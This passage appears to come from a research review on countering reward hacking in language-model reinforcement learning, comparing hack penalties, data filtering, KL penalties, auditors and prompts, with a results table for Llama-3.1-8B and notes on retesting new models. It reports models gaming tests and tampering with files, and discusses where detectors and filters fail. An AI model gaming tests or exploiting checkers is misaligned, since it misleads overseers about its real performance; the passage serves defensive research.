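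Another repair is to penalize detected hacks. In the number game of Khalifa and colleagues, every hack changes a file, so a file comparison can trigger the penalty, though most environments have no such simple detector. The penalties held hacking below 20 percent while the model continued to improve at the puzzles. Larger penalties also reduced hacking on unrelated Python problems, from 38 to 15 percent.

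### Removing examples of exploits

Removing the few cheating solutions from Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuning data prevented hacking and gave the highest true reward of any intervention they tried. This requires an exact check of every example, but only once, before training. The flaw in the reward remains, and any model that learns about it some other way can still exploit it.

Checking final answers may not be enough. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, by Azarbal and co-authors, describes prompting a model to hack, discarding every answer that hacked, and fine-tuning on the remaining honest answers without the prompt. GPT-4o hacked more after this training. Half of the reasoning in the data mentioned a test case and about a third stated an aim to pass the tests, so the model may have learned to think about the tests even though every answer was honest. Two other models,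 which had hacked often before this training, hacked less after it, but still more than after standard training.

Hu, Wright and colleagues changed how often models hacked by training them on documents that only discuss reward hacking, so a thorough filter would have to cover pretraining data too. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering dangerous scientific and technical content from pretraining data used less than 1 percent of the training compute, but did not stop models from using the same knowledge when it appeared in the prompt. Filtering probably also wouldn't stop a model from using exploits it can find by reading the checker.

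### Limiting the search

Beigi and colleagues compared a KL penalty, which limits the search, with two methods that change the reward. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems where the model could see the tests.

| Training | Responses that game the tests | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No defence | 56.9% | 37.1% |
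| KL penalty | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor lowers the reward | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The penalty left most of the gaming in place and eliminated about two-fifths of the improvement in problems solved. It restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones. A more selective limit may do better. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that an extra term in the training objective cut hacking on coding tasks from 49.8 percent to almost zero and kept most of the gain in accuracy. The paper attributes the drop in hacking to the model having fewer chances to sample an exploit and have it reinforced.

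Prompts that forbid tampering also narrow what a policy tries, sometimes too much. Khalifa and colleagues' strictest prompt quickly suppressed hacking, but the share of puzzles the model actually solved fell to zero. With a milder version, the model solved about 40 percent, compared with 78 percent after the data was cleaned.

### When a test result expires

A test that finds no hacking gives an upper bound on the hacking rate of the policy tested, but not of a new model. The new model may have been trained on descriptions of the exploit, including the papers that document it, or it may be better at working out the exploit from the checker. If it uses the exploit once in a thousand attempts, it would hack about 51 times in a run of 51,200 rollouts, even if reinforcement never raised that rate.

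Some of the work can be reused when the model changes. In Lyu and colleagues' method, the rate at which a judge accepts each pattern depends on the judge, so a developer can reuse it until the judge changes and only has to remeasure how often the new policy writes each pattern. Repaired flaws in the reward also stay repaired, whereas a KL penalty or a filtered dataset protects only the run or model that uses it.

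Repeating the test takes little compute compared with training. If the new model uses its exploit about once in a thousand attempts, 10,000 attempts would almost certainly reveal it, provided that the evaluator's checker can recognize it.
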